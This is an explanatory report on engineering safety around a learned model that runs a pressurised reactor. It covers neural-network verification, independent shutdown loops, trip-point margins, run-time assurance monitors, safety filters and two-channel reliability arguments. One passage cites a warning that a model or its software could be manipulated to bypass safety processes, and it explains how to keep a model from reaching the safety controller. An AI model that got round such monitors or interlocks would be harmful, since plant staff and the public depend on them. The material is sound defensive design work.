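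Suppose a tiny network reads the pressure p in bar and the temperature t in degrees Celsius. Its only hidden neuron calculates h = max(0, 2p − 0.1t), and the network requests a shutdown if h − 9 is above zero. An engineer wants to prove that it requests a shutdown whenever p is between 10 and 12 and t is between 80 and 100. In this region, 2p is between 20 and 24 and 0.1t is between 8 and 10, so h is between 10 and 16. The score h − 9 is therefore at least 1, which proves the property for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region. If the region started at 9 bar, the lowest score would be −1, at 9 bar and 100 degrees, and that input would be a counterexample.

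In a larger network, ranges like these become too wide because the calculation ignores how the neurons depend on each other. It might give a minimum score of −3 when no real input scores below 1. The leading verifiers calculate tighter ranges and, if these are still inconclusive, split the problem into smaller parts and try again.

### What verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published ten properties for these networks. One property is that a network must not advise that no turn is necessary when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

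Researchers check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for 186 checks in total. Each check originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three verifiers settled all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. The verifiers proved that the property held in 139 checks and found counterexamples in the other 47.

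*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes problems ranging from the stability of a drone's controller to image recognition. The networks in that year's competition had up to 138 million parameters. In 2026 the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition. The table shows some of its results.

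| Task | Parameters per network | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone's controller | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
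| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some properties of the large image classifier allow only one pixel to change, so the verifier has a small region of inputs to check. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer properties, left out those that a simple method could easily prove. The traffic sign results are the most worrying for anyone building the stop-sign system in the AMLAS example. The best of the three networks classified 96% of German test images correctly, but the verifier could not prove any of the 45 properties about small changes to the pixels.

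A reactor network that reads a few instruments would be closer to the first three rows, so a useful proof is realistic, though attempting it might uncover problems. The designer would probably want to prove that a higher pressure reading never cancels a shutdown request. A 2026 set contained 50 similar "monotonicity" properties for the collision-avoidance networks, and four verifiers found counterexamples to all 50.

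Language models are much harder to verify formally. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examined whether GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters, would keep predicting the same next word after a slight change to its input. Using a safety margin based on experiments, the method certified 54% of 50 inputs for one size of change, but some certificates with this margin were wrong. A larger margin eliminated the known errors but reduced the rate to 40%. Because this margin also comes from experiments, the remaining certificates are not strict proofs.

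Verifiers also make mistakes. In 2026 the organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools for incorrect results or missing counterexamples, including the winner for one answer. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no penalties, although its developers had created it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. This may be real progress, but the set contains very few false properties that could expose a mistaken proof. A designer could require two independent verifiers to agree. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to eventually include proofs in their output.

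Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a borderline input may give different answers on different hardware. The reactor's designer should therefore prove the property with some margin.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof covers only the input region and outputs specified in the property, which may not represent the hazard. Suppose a verifier proves that the reactor's network always requests a shutdown when the pressure reading is above 9.5 bar. If a deposit blocks the line to the transmitter, the reading may stay at 7 bar while the vessel reaches 12 bar. The proof is still correct, but the network may never request the shutdown.

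The region may also be too small to matter in practice. One set of competition problems in 2026 concerned robots that recognise objects after their camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. The winner proved 93 of the 100 properties, but a working robot's camera moves much further.

For this reason, AMLAS requires engineers to justify separately that the formal property expresses the intent of the safety requirement and that the mathematical model matches the real network and its surroundings. These are judgements for people who understand the process. If they can define the danger exactly with a few readings, they could often program the trip directly, without a network. The proof is more useful when the network also makes less obvious decisions, because the proof guarantees a minimum response in the obvious cases.

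Most of these properties also concern a single output, but an overpressure develops over time. Some verifiers can analyse a network together with a model of the equipment it controls, though the result depends on how accurately that model describes the reactor.

Within these limits, a proof can greatly reduce the number of tests. Suppose 90% of real overpressures enter the proven region early enough for a shutdown. The model can then fail only on the other 10%, and it may miss up to 1.6% of those without exceeding its overall allowance of 0.0016. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 186 failure-free tests outside the region, instead of the 1,871 needed without the proof. But if the region covers only 80% of real overpressures, the same tests establish only a PFD of at most 0.0032, twice the allowance.

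### Can design evidence become a PFD?

Several researchers have tried to express the strength of a safety case as a number. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) uses standard argument patterns for a parking system's object detector and calculates confidence values from evidence about the model and its operation. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes updating confidence in a safety argument while the system runs. Subjective logic gives separate values to belief in a claim, disbelief in it and the remaining uncertainty.

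The overall confidence depends heavily on how a method combines confidence in the supporting claims. Suppose the reactor claim needs five supporting claims, and the assessor is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the confidence that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or 77%. If they are either all true or all false, it is 95%. Without an assumption about how they are related, it could be as low as 75%. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) looks for consistent rules for combining confidence.

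*A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) investigates a further difficulty, the size of the safety case. With 50 independent claims at 95% confidence each, the combined confidence would be only 8%, so a detailed safety case could look worse than a vague one.

Even an agreed confidence value would not be a PFD. An assessor who is 95% sure that the training data is complete still doesn't know how many overpressures the model will miss. Burton uses the failure rate in tests in place of the PFD, and uses other evidence to argue that this rate is meaningful. No accepted rule converts a good development log or a complete dataset into a particular PFD.

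An assessor could use the design evidence to set the initial confidence in conservative Bayesian inference, but AMLAS has no rule for choosing that confidence. For the reactor's shutdown, starting at 50% confidence instead of 90% makes the test almost four times as long.

A reasonable reply is that conventional software has the same problem. IEC lets a designer who has met all the requirements claim the target PFD, although no calculation shows that the code reviews and other measures for SIL 2 produce a PFD below 0.01. It would be inconsistent to reject a learned model only because nobody can make this calculation for its development process.

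AMLAS evidence still deserves less credit than the conventional measures. Engineers have used those measures for decades, and aviation's safety record gives some reason to trust careful development of ordinary code. IEC also specifies which measures each SIL needs, while AMLAS does not distinguish between a model for SIL 2 and one for SIL 3. Developers have applied AMLAS to emergency braking, sepsis treatment and wildfire alerts, but Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating how well it works. Without records of how often models developed this way fail in service, an assessor has less reason to accept a target PFD based on the process alone.

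## Where does the safety floor sit, and how is its limit set?

The reactor's safety floor is outside the control system. The shutdown loop has its own pressure transmitters, logic, power supply and valve, and the relief valve works mechanically. To keep the pressure from exceeding 12 bar, the loop has to trip at 11.3 bar or lower. The model works under a lower limit, such as 10.8 bar, so that its ordinary mistakes don't trip the loop and stop production.

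### From the model to the vessel

Suppose the model controls the feed and requests more of it when the pressure is already high. The request first reaches a conventional program in the control system, which reduces it if it exceeds fixed limits. The feed controller then moves the control valve. If the pressure still rises, an alarm sounds, then the shutdown loop closes a separate valve in the feed line, and finally the relief valve opens. A training presentation by the automation company Honeywell (2017) shows the same order, with process control first, then the operator's response, automatic shutdown and mechanical shutdown.

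| Layer | Acts at | Effect | What the model can write to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed control | All pressures | Moves the control valve | The requested feed rate |
| Command limits | Up to 10.8 bar | Reduce the requested feed | Nothing |
| Alarm and operator | 10.8 bar | The operator can cut the feed | Its own messages, but not the alarm |
| Shutdown loop | 11.3 bar | Closes the shutdown valve | Nothing |
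| Relief valve | 12 bar | Releases gas from the vessel | Nothing |

The alarm is of little use in a fast overpressure. At 0.05 bar a second, the pressure rises from 10.8 to 11.3 bar in only 10 seconds.

A designer can put protection in the command path between the model and the control valve, or give the protection its own valve. A check in the command path is cheap and can correct a bad command without stopping production, but if the control valve sticks open, correcting the command will not close it. The *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) of PTQ, a refining industry magazine, gives a strict rule that the shutdown system must share no sensor, logic or final element with the control system. The command limits in the table break this rule because they act through the control valve. They define the model's operating envelope but are not part of the safety floor.

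### What makes the shutdown loop a floor

Engineers have to trace network connections as well as read the control program to confirm that the model cannot change the loop's trip point, delay its action or switch it off. A model that cannot write to the safety controller may still have access to the engineering computer that programs it. CISA and its partners list the bypassing of safety processes among the significant risks of AI in plants, and warn that someone could manipulate a model or its software to get around safety measures. A physical key switch on the safety controller would block the route through the engineering computer, because a person must turn the key before anyone can change the program.

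The same agencies say that language models typically run on business networks and may use data exported from the plant. A model that only analyses such data needs only a one-way connection. But some modern local controllers run small trained models, in some cases to keep equipment in a known safe state. If a plant installed such a model on its safety controller, the model would be inside the safety floor.

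The loop must also work without any input from the model. If it used the model's estimate of the pressure, or waited for the model to confirm a high reading, a wrong or missing output could prevent the shutdown. The loop should work the same way when the model's computer is switched off.

Finally, the loop should act when it loses its signal or power. In a common design, compressed air holds the shutdown valve open against a spring, so a cut cable, a failed power supply or a burst air line lets the spring close the valve. This turns many equipment faults into unnecessary stops instead of missed shutdowns, although it doesn't help if the valve has seized or a transmitter is stuck at a plausible 9 bar. The cooling and stirring need to keep running if the loop loses its signal or power, because the reactor may depend on them after the feed stops.

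### Calculating the trip point

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) explains that US nuclear regulations require automatic protective action to be set so that it corrects the situation before a safety limit is exceeded. The same principle works for the reactor, where the setting is 12 bar minus an allowance for whatever could go wrong before the feed stops.

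Suppose the fastest credible overpressure raises the pressure by 0.05 bar a second. The loop takes 10 seconds to act: perhaps 1 second for the transmitters, 1 for the logic and 8 for the valve to close. During this time the pressure rises by another 0.5 bar. The transmitters may also read 0.2 bar too low. The highest acceptable trip point is therefore

12 − (0.05 × 10) − 0.2 = 11.3 bar

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. A PTQ case study of a steam system at a British refinery estimated the response time of a shutdown loop at 15 to 60 seconds. The table shows how these times and other changes would affect the reactor.

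| Assumption changed | Highest trip point |
|---|---|
| None | 11.3 bar |
| The loop takes 15 seconds | 11.05 bar |
| The loop takes 60 seconds | 8.8 bar |
| The pressure rises by 0.1 bar a second | 10.8 bar |
| Material already in the vessel adds 0.3 bar after the valve closes | 11.0 bar |

Measurement error needs as much care as the speed of the loop. The US standard that the NRC endorses specifies a range that covers each random error with 95% probability, at 95% confidence. Transmitters also drift between calibrations. In an NRC example, a transmitter may drift by 0.25% of its range in six months but stays in service for two years. Adding the drifts for the four six-month periods gives 1%, while combining them as independent random errors gives 0.5%. For a transmitter with a 20 bar range, that is 0.2 or 0.1 bar. At the larger figure, drift alone would use up the reactor's whole allowance.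 The NRC reports that plants have had operating problems because they did not allow enough for such changes.

A common rule of thumb adds more margin. According to InstMC, the British Institute of Measurement and Control, the loop should respond in less than half the time between the trip point and the harm. With the trip at 11.3 bar and the transmitters reading 0.2 bar low, that time is exactly 10 seconds, and the loop needs all of it. To follow the rule, the designer would have to allow more than 20 seconds and set the trip just below 10.8 bar. InstMC asks what this judgement is based on. The extra margin makes sense if the valve might become slower with age, but if the designer has already assumed the slowest valve and the fastest reaction, the margin may allow for the same uncertainty twice.

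Engineers also disagree about when process safety time starts. The IEC definition starts it at the original failure, whereas InstMC starts it at the trip point. If the cooling failed at 9 bar, the pressure would take 60 seconds to reach 12 bar, but only the last 14 seconds would come after the 11.3 bar trip point. Comparing the loop's 10 seconds with the full 60 would make the design look far safer than it is. For this reason, PTQ uses a separate name for the time after the trip point. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, reports that the IEC 61511 committee is replacing "process safety time" with "maximum equipment response time".

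### Leaving room between the model and the trip

The gap between the model's limit of 10.8 bar and the shutdown's trip point of 11.3 bar has to cover errors in two sets of transmitters. If the control system's transmitter reads 0.2 bar low, the true pressure may be 11.0 bar when the display shows 10.8. If the shutdown's transmitters read 0.2 bar high, the loop trips at a true pressure of 11.1 bar, which leaves only 0.1 bar for overshoot. With a gap of 0.3 bar, the reactor could trip even though the model stayed within its limit and every transmitter was within tolerance.

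A trip point that varied with the rate of rise would give the model more room. The loop could trip when the reading, plus ten times its rise per second, plus the 0.2 bar allowance, reached 12 bar. At a rise of 0.05 bar a second, the trip point would again be 11.3 bar, but at 0.01 bar a second it would be 11.7. At 0.1 bar a second it would be 10.8, so the loop would also protect against faster events than the fixed trip can handle. But small errors in the readings can cause large errors in the calculated rate, and an error of 0.02 bar a second would move the trip point by 0.2 bar.

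This calculation illustrates an idea behind most of the more elaborate designs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between states that are within the limits now and states from which the system can stay within them. A car travelling at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall has not hit anything, but it cannot stop in time. Likewise, a reactor at 11.9 bar with the pressure rising quickly is still below its limit, but the shutdown valve cannot close soon enough to keep it there, so the protection has to act earlier.

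### Backup, supervision and redundancy

In a late draft of TR 5469, Egawa and Mariani found three ways to arrange protection around a model. The contents list of the published edition, from Standards Australia, includes sections on all three.

In the *backup* pattern, a conventional function takes over when a detector finds unsafe conditions. The backup can perform worse than the model, and may simply stop the process. The reactor's shutdown loop is a backup. In the *supervision* pattern, a conventional program restricts the model to commands that engineers consider safe. The reactor's command limits work this way.

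*Redundancy* is for cases where engineers know neither a suitable backup nor suitable limits. Several models each calculate an answer, and a voter or other program combines the results. Egawa and Mariani suggest using different teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and hardware to make shared mistakes less likely. This is the weakest basis for a floor because the protection still consists of learned models. If two teams train their models on the same reactor simulator, both models could miss a cause of overpressure that the simulator leaves out. The pattern is mainly of interest for hazards that a simple sensor cannot detect.

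The European space industry calls a similar arrangement a "safety cage". ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) gives guidelines for using models inside one, but does not cover software in category A, the most critical.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The *Simplex architecture*, from the 1990s, applies the backup pattern to systems that have to keep running. A complex controller normally operates the equipment. When a monitor detects that the system is close to violating its safety limits, a switch hands control to a simpler, verified controller.

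The monitor can decide by simulating the backup. On the reactor, it could calculate every second what would happen if, one second later, the feed stopped and the cooling went to full power. If the predicted pressure stayed below the limit and the reactor ended in a known safe condition, the model would keep control. Otherwise the backup would take over at once. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this is often easier than working out every safe state in advance, but that longer predictions are more sensitive to noise and to errors in the simulation.

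The designer also has to decide when the model gets control back. If it regained control as soon as the pressure dropped below the threshold, the system could switch back and forth rapidly and wear out the valves. A *latched* system keeps the backup in control until a separate condition is met. For the reactor's shutdown, that condition should be a reset by a person who has found the cause.

In aviation, this approach is generally called *run-time assurance*. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), known as F3269, sets out an architecture for it. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, a switch selects the source of the commands, and one or more recovery functions keep the aircraft safe. Every part needs evidence that meets aviation standards except the "complex function", which can be a learned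 model.

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped to write this edition, explain the thinking behind it in *ASTM F3269*. The designer first determines the level of assurance that the complex function's task would normally require. The monitor, switch and recovery functions must then meet that level. Adding a monitor therefore lets the designer demonstrate the required assurance in simpler parts, but does not lower the level required.

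They also require *coverage*, which means that at every operating point a monitor can detect the misbehaviour and a recovery function can deal with it. Where either is missing, the designer must develop it or forbid operation there. If engineers had analysed the reactor's shutdown for only two recipes, the model could not run a third, even if it had learned how to. The monitor's threshold must also leave enough room for the recovery to work. ASTM counts any violation of the outer bounds as a failure of the run-time assurance system, even if the violation began with a bad command from the model.

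F3269 gives the example of an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a recovery function takes over, and the pilot can disengage the autopilot or take the controls. This is more permissive than the example classification in TR 5469, which rules out online learning whenever the model can affect a safety function. ASTM also wants developers to be able to update the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. A reactor owner could similarly retrain the feed model without reassessing the shutdown loop, as long as the new version did not cause more demands on the loop than it was designed for.

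### Filters that change a command

Switching replaces the model's command completely. A *safety filter* based on optimisation instead looks for the safe command closest to the one the model requested. Many of these filters use a *control barrier function*, written h, which is zero at the limit and positive on the safe side of it. For the reactor's operating envelope, h could be 10.8 − p, where p is the pressure in bar. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

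dh/dt ≥ −α × h

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a positive number the designer chooses. The inequality lets the margin shrink, but more and more slowly as the limit gets closer. At the limit, h is zero, so the margin may not shrink at all. If the system starts on the safe side and always satisfies the inequality, it never crosses the limit.

With α at 0.05 per second, the pressure may rise by at most 0.05 × (10.8 − p) bar a second, which is 0.05 at 9.8 bar, 0.01 at 10.6 bar and zero at 10.8 bar. Suppose a feed of 60 kg a minute keeps the pressure steady, each extra kilogram a minute raises the pressure by 0.001 bar a second, and the model's command is 90 kg a minute. At 9.8 bar, the filter passes the command unchanged because the pressure would rise by only 0.03 bar a second. The filter reduces the feed to 70 kg a minute at 10.6 bar and to 60 at 10.8 bar.

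The guarantee depends on how accurate the equation for the reactor is. Suppose the cooling partly fails and adds a pressure rise of 0.04 bar a second that the equation does not include. At 10.6 bar, the filter still allows a feed of 70, but the pressure rises by 0.05 bar a second instead of 0.01. The filter keeps reducing the feed after the pressure passes 10.8 bar, but not fast enough to prevent a trip at 11.3 bar. The shutdown loop needs no equation while the reactor is running because it only compares the pressure with a limit, although engineers had to estimate the fastest pressure rise to choose that limit. A filter is therefore useful for keeping the model inside its envelope, but it is a poor substitute for the trip.

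A basic filter also chooses each correction based only on the present moment, so a small correction now may lead to a larger one later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) adds a learned estimate of future corrections while keeping the original safety conditions. In 100 simulated collision-avoidance cases, this cut the average intervention effort by about half. Under the paper's assumptions, a bad estimate could make the filter less efficient but not less safe, because the safety conditions don't depend on the estimate.

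Filtering commands does not always help. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) tested two protections for small drones with unreliable satellite navigation. A barrier filter on the learned controller's commands did not measurably improve safety, whereas correcting the controller's position data using worst-case assumptions reduced near collisions by 90%. The command filter checked only one step ahead and disrupted the multi-step manoeuvres the controller had learned. But correcting the inputs cannot provide a floor, since the aircraft still depends on the learned controller to respond properly. On the reactor, it could be a good way to reduce the number of demands on the floor.

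### Tests on a fighter jet and a robot arm

Some of the best evidence from real equipment comes from flight tests of a modified F-16. In September 2024, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested a barrier-based filter on the aircraft in 14 scenarios over five flights (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). A human pilot stood in for the AI and deliberately tried to break the limits.

The filter continuously simulated a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, to calculate how much margin remained. It then blended the pilot's command with the backup's. The backup's share was e^(−βh), where h is the margin and β is a positive setting, so the pilot had almost full control when the margin was large and none when it reached zero.

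The aircraft stayed between its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet and did not cross the boundary of a restricted area. Its measured acceleration went outside the limits of 0.2 and 4 g by fractions of a g. The filter had kept its commands within the limits, but the aircraft's response was more complicated than the simplified equations assumed. Singletary and colleagues suggest an extra margin or a better model of the response. The reactor's allowance of 0.5 bar for a slow loop serves the same purpose as the extra margin.

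Fourteen scenarios are also very few for a reliability claim. Even if each one counted as an independent, representative demand and the small overshoots did not count as failures, the zero-failure rule would support only a PFD below about 0.19 at 95% confidence, which does not reach SIL 1. The flights show that the method can work on a fast, complicated machine, but not how often it would fail.

Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, used the architectures in TR 5469 to build a "safety envelope" for the technology company Hitachi. Its *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a simulated test with a controller that had learned by trial and error to move a workpiece with a robot arm while a person entered the same workspace. In 10,000 scenarios, every protective measure increased the share that ended safely, and all of them together worked better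 than any one alone. But the envelope sometimes intervened when the controller would have finished the task safely anyway. Fraunhofer IKS considered the lost productivity acceptable.

### Limits that are too cautious

The F-16's filter was also too cautious in places. It activated relatively far from the lower altitude limit, and when the pilot kept pushing towards the limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down. A stronger response near the limit could have reduced the bouncing but would have taken more control away from the pilot.

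Setting the reactor's trip point too low could make the process less safe as well as less productive. If normal operation takes the pressure above 10.8 bar twelve times a year but almost never above 11.3, lowering the trip point to 10.8 would cause about twelve unnecessary stops a year. In the earlier example of false shutdown requests, that many stops created more demands than the loop could handle.

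Unnecessary stops also give people a reason to disable the protection. The US Air Force faced this problem with its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which rolls an F-16 upright and pulls it up when it is about to hit the ground. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a pilot said during its development that pilots would probably switch it off after a single false activation. The developers therefore ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering.

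To find out what counted as interference, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the developers decided that an activation was not a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to pull up. Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying, or turn the system off. In May 2016, less than two years after its introduction, Auto GCAS saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a turn at almost 9 g.

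An off switch suits a fighter jet better than a reactor, because a pilot who turns off Auto GCAS can still see the ground and pull up, while an operator has only seconds to respond to a fast overpressure. Auto GCAS's low-flying mode is a more useful precedent for reactors. If the pressure has to be higher during start-up, engineers can analyse a second trip point for that period in advance, so that nobody has to bypass the loop.

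The shutdown loop leaves only 0.0016 of the reactor's allowed PFD unused. If overpressures were equally likely at any time, bypassing the loop for 14 hours a year would use up that margin. A bypass during start-up could use it up sooner, because faults are often more likely then.

A learned model can give the plant's managers another reason to raise both the envelope and the trip point. If the reactor produces more at a higher pressure, a model trained to maximise output will tend to operate close to 10.8 bar. The 2017 edition of F3269 advised designers to treat repeated activations of the recovery function in one flight as a possible sign that the complex function was not working properly. Likewise, if the reactor trips frequently, engineers should examine the model before they consider moving the trip point.

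If the limit is too restrictive, better equipment can raise it without reducing the protection. A valve that closed 4 seconds sooner would raise the highest acceptable trip point to 11.5 bar, and transmitters with half the error would raise it to 11.6 bar.

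## How much does the floor reduce what must be proved about the model?

If the reactor's shutdown loop meets its PFD target by itself, the designer doesn't have to show that the model can detect an overpressure, only that it rarely causes one and cannot interfere with the loop. If the designer instead counts the model as a second protection beside simple trip logic, the model needs roughly a hundred simulated tests rather than the 1,871 it would need as the only logic, but the claim then depends on how often a single cause defeats both protections.

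### When the model gets no credit

Suppose the model controls the feed, and the conventional loop, with its PFD of 0.0034, provides all of the SIL 2 protection. Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To* reproduces IEC's summary of the conditions for keeping such a control system outside the safety system. The designer must identify all of the control system's reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes, in addition to meeting the conditions on the minimum assumed failure rate, the evidence for that rate and the separation from the protection.

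Engineers can list the ways a network can fail by looking at what it controls, although nobody can list them by reading its weights. If the model can write only one number, the requested feed rate, that number can be too high or too low, change too quickly, or stop updating. Engineers can calculate the effect of each failure without understanding the network. A language model that can also start pumps and change recipes has far more ways to fail, so restricting a model's write access reduces the evidence needed about it.

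If the loop's PFD is 0.0034, the model is allowed to cause at most 0.047 overpressures a year. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit, the zero-failure rule requires 64 reactor-years in which the model causes no overpressure. A simulator running a thousand times faster than the plant would cover that in about 23 days. The table shows how a lower PFD reduces the number of reactor-years required.

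| PFD of the loop | Overpressures allowed per year | Share left for the model | Reactor-years without one, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 0.0034 | 0.147 | 0.047 | 64 |
| 0.00129 | 0.388 | 0.288 | 10 |
| 0.0005 | 1 | 0.9 | 3.3 |

Without a shutdown loop, only the relief valve could prevent a bad feed command from causing a burst. The reactor could then tolerate at most 0.0005 overpressures a year. Even if the model were the only cause of overpressures, showing that it stayed within this limit would take about 6,000 reactor-years. A shutdown loop that fails on one demand in 294 makes the tolerable rate 294 times higher.

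Testing the model cannot replace inspecting the network connections and access rights, because tests can miss a route that a well-behaved model never uses. Where one system runs both safety functions and other functions, IEC considers them independent enough only if neither a failure of the other functions nor programming access to them can cause a dangerous failure of the safety functions. Ed Marszal, who heads Kenexis, says bypass switches should be checked too, since one switch that disables several devices can accidentally remove several protections.

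When the plant retrains the model, the results of this inspection remain valid, but the evidence about the demand rate does not.

### Why two failure probabilities do not simply multiply

Suppose the designer wants to claim additional risk reduction from a model that requests shutdowns alongside the conventional logic. If each misses 1% of overpressures, the chance that both miss the same one is 0.01% only when their misses are statistically independent.

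That estimate is correct only if the channels fail independently. Suppose instead that 10% of overpressures are difficult, for example because the pressure rises unusually fast. Each channel misses a tenth of the difficult overpressures and none of the others, so each still misses 1% overall. But both miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of all overpressures, ten times the first estimate.

Experiments with real programs have found this kind of overlap. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, cite work in which Knight and Leveson firmly rejected the idea that separately written programs fail independently, but found that using several programs still brought a considerable benefit on average. An assessor cannot work out the PFD of a particular pair from an average benefit, and measuring how far two programs' failures overlap is about as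 hard as testing the whole system.

### The result of Littlewood and Rushby

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way around this for one type of two-channel design. Channel A is complex, so we expect it to fail occasionally. Channel B is so simple that they call it "possibly perfect", meaning that it may contain no faults and so never fail dangerously, however long it runs. On the reactor, A would be the model and B a conventional program that compares the pressure with the trip point.

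The argument uses two probabilities of different kinds. PA is the probability that A fails on a demand. PB is the probability that B is imperfect, which means that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The proof is short:

1. The shutdown fails only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect.
3. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The probability that both fail is then at most the probability that A fails on this demand and B is imperfect.
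4. B is either perfect or imperfect for all demands. If PA is known, learning that B is imperfect therefore says nothing about whether A will fail on this particular one.
5. The probability that both fail is therefore at most PA × PB.

Difficult demands no longer invalidate the multiplication, because step 3 already assumes the largest possible overlap between the two channels' failures. If PA is 0.05 and PB is 0.02, both channels fail on at most one demand in 1,000.

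The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its primary protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, and its much simpler secondary system was hard-wired. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues) reports that the primary system originally needed a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.0001, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that a PFD of 0.001, ten times less demanding, would be enough, partly because the secondary system could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the lower claim for the primary system, and later tests supported it with high confidence.

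### What the result assumes

The proof leaves out hardware failures, which the designer must add separately. It also assumes that the two channels share very little equipment and that "perfect" means meeting the right requirement. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A300 that stalled in 1997. Its monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as physically implausible, and therefore as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the main flight displays while the pilots were trying to recover. The monitor had worked as specified, so a proof of its code would not have helped.

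A learned model could hardly serve as channel B, because that channel must plausibly be perfect and we expect a learned model to make some errors. Even a conventional channel can no longer be considered perfect if it fails once in its final tests, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the whole channel.

A PB of 0.02 means that the assessor sees a 2% chance that the trip logic has a fault, not that the logic fails on two demands in 100. If a hundred reactors use the same logic, all of them have the fault or none does. In the worst case allowed by the proof, a fault would leave the model as the only effective protection, with a PFD of 0.05, and the vessel would burst ten times as often as the owner can tolerate. The average of 0.001 combines a 98% chance of no fault with a 2% chance of a fault that could be this serious.

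PA is also an average, so the assessor cannot simply use the upper limit from a test. After 59 failure-free simulated overpressures, the assessor can be 95% confident that the model's PFD is 0.05 or less, which leaves a 5% doubt. Bishop and colleagues show that if someone has a doubt x that the PFD is y or less, the cautious value to use is x + y − xy, which here is 0.0975. If 113 failure-free tests make the assessor 99% confident that the PFD is 0.04 or less, the cautious value is 0.0496, which supports a PA of 0.05. The usual conditions on simulated tests still apply.

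Littlewood and Rushby extend their result to a complex system that runs continuously while a simple monitor watches it. The rate of undetected dangerous failures is at most the complex system's failure rate times the probability that the monitor is imperfect, plus the rate of failures from anything the two share. Guidelines for aircraft systems similarly suggest that an operating channel developed to level C and a monitor developed to level A, the strictest level, can together meet the requirements for level A.

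### Adding failures that defeat both channels

A common cause can defeat both channels even if the trip logic has no programming fault. Littlewood and Rushby give this event its own probability, c, and assume that the system then always fails. The PFD is at most

c + (1 − c) × PA × PB

They suggest 0.00001 for c, 0.001 for PA and 0.01 for PB, which gives a PFD of about 0.00002. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* repeats the calculation with a PB of 0.001 and gets about 0.000011. Reducing the simple channel's PB tenfold therefore cuts the PFD by less than half, because c now accounts for most of it.

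For the reactor, take a PA of 0.05, a PB of 0.02 and a c of 0.001 for design mistakes that affect both channels:

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.002

This is well below the limit of 0.005, but it excludes the transmitters and valves. Including them brings the total to about 0.0033 with the 61508 Association's more optimistic equipment figures, and to 0.0054, above the limit, with its less optimistic ones. Adding the figures is slightly pessimistic, because a model with its own transmitters could still act after some failures of the loop's transmitters, but both channels depend on the same valves.

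Now suppose both channels read the same pressure transmitter, and a deposit in the line to the transmitter makes it read low during 9 of every 1,000 overpressures. This raises c to 0.01 and the PFD to 0.011, more than twice the limit. Even if the model made no mistakes of its own, the PFD would still be 0.01.

The table shows the highest PFD the model could have, if PB is 0.02 and the whole function must stay at or below 0.005.

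| c | Equipment ignored | Equipment PFD of 0.00129 | Equipment PFD of 0.0034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.245 | 0.18 | 0.075 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.135 | 0.03 |
| 0.003 | 0.1 | 0.035 | None is low enough |
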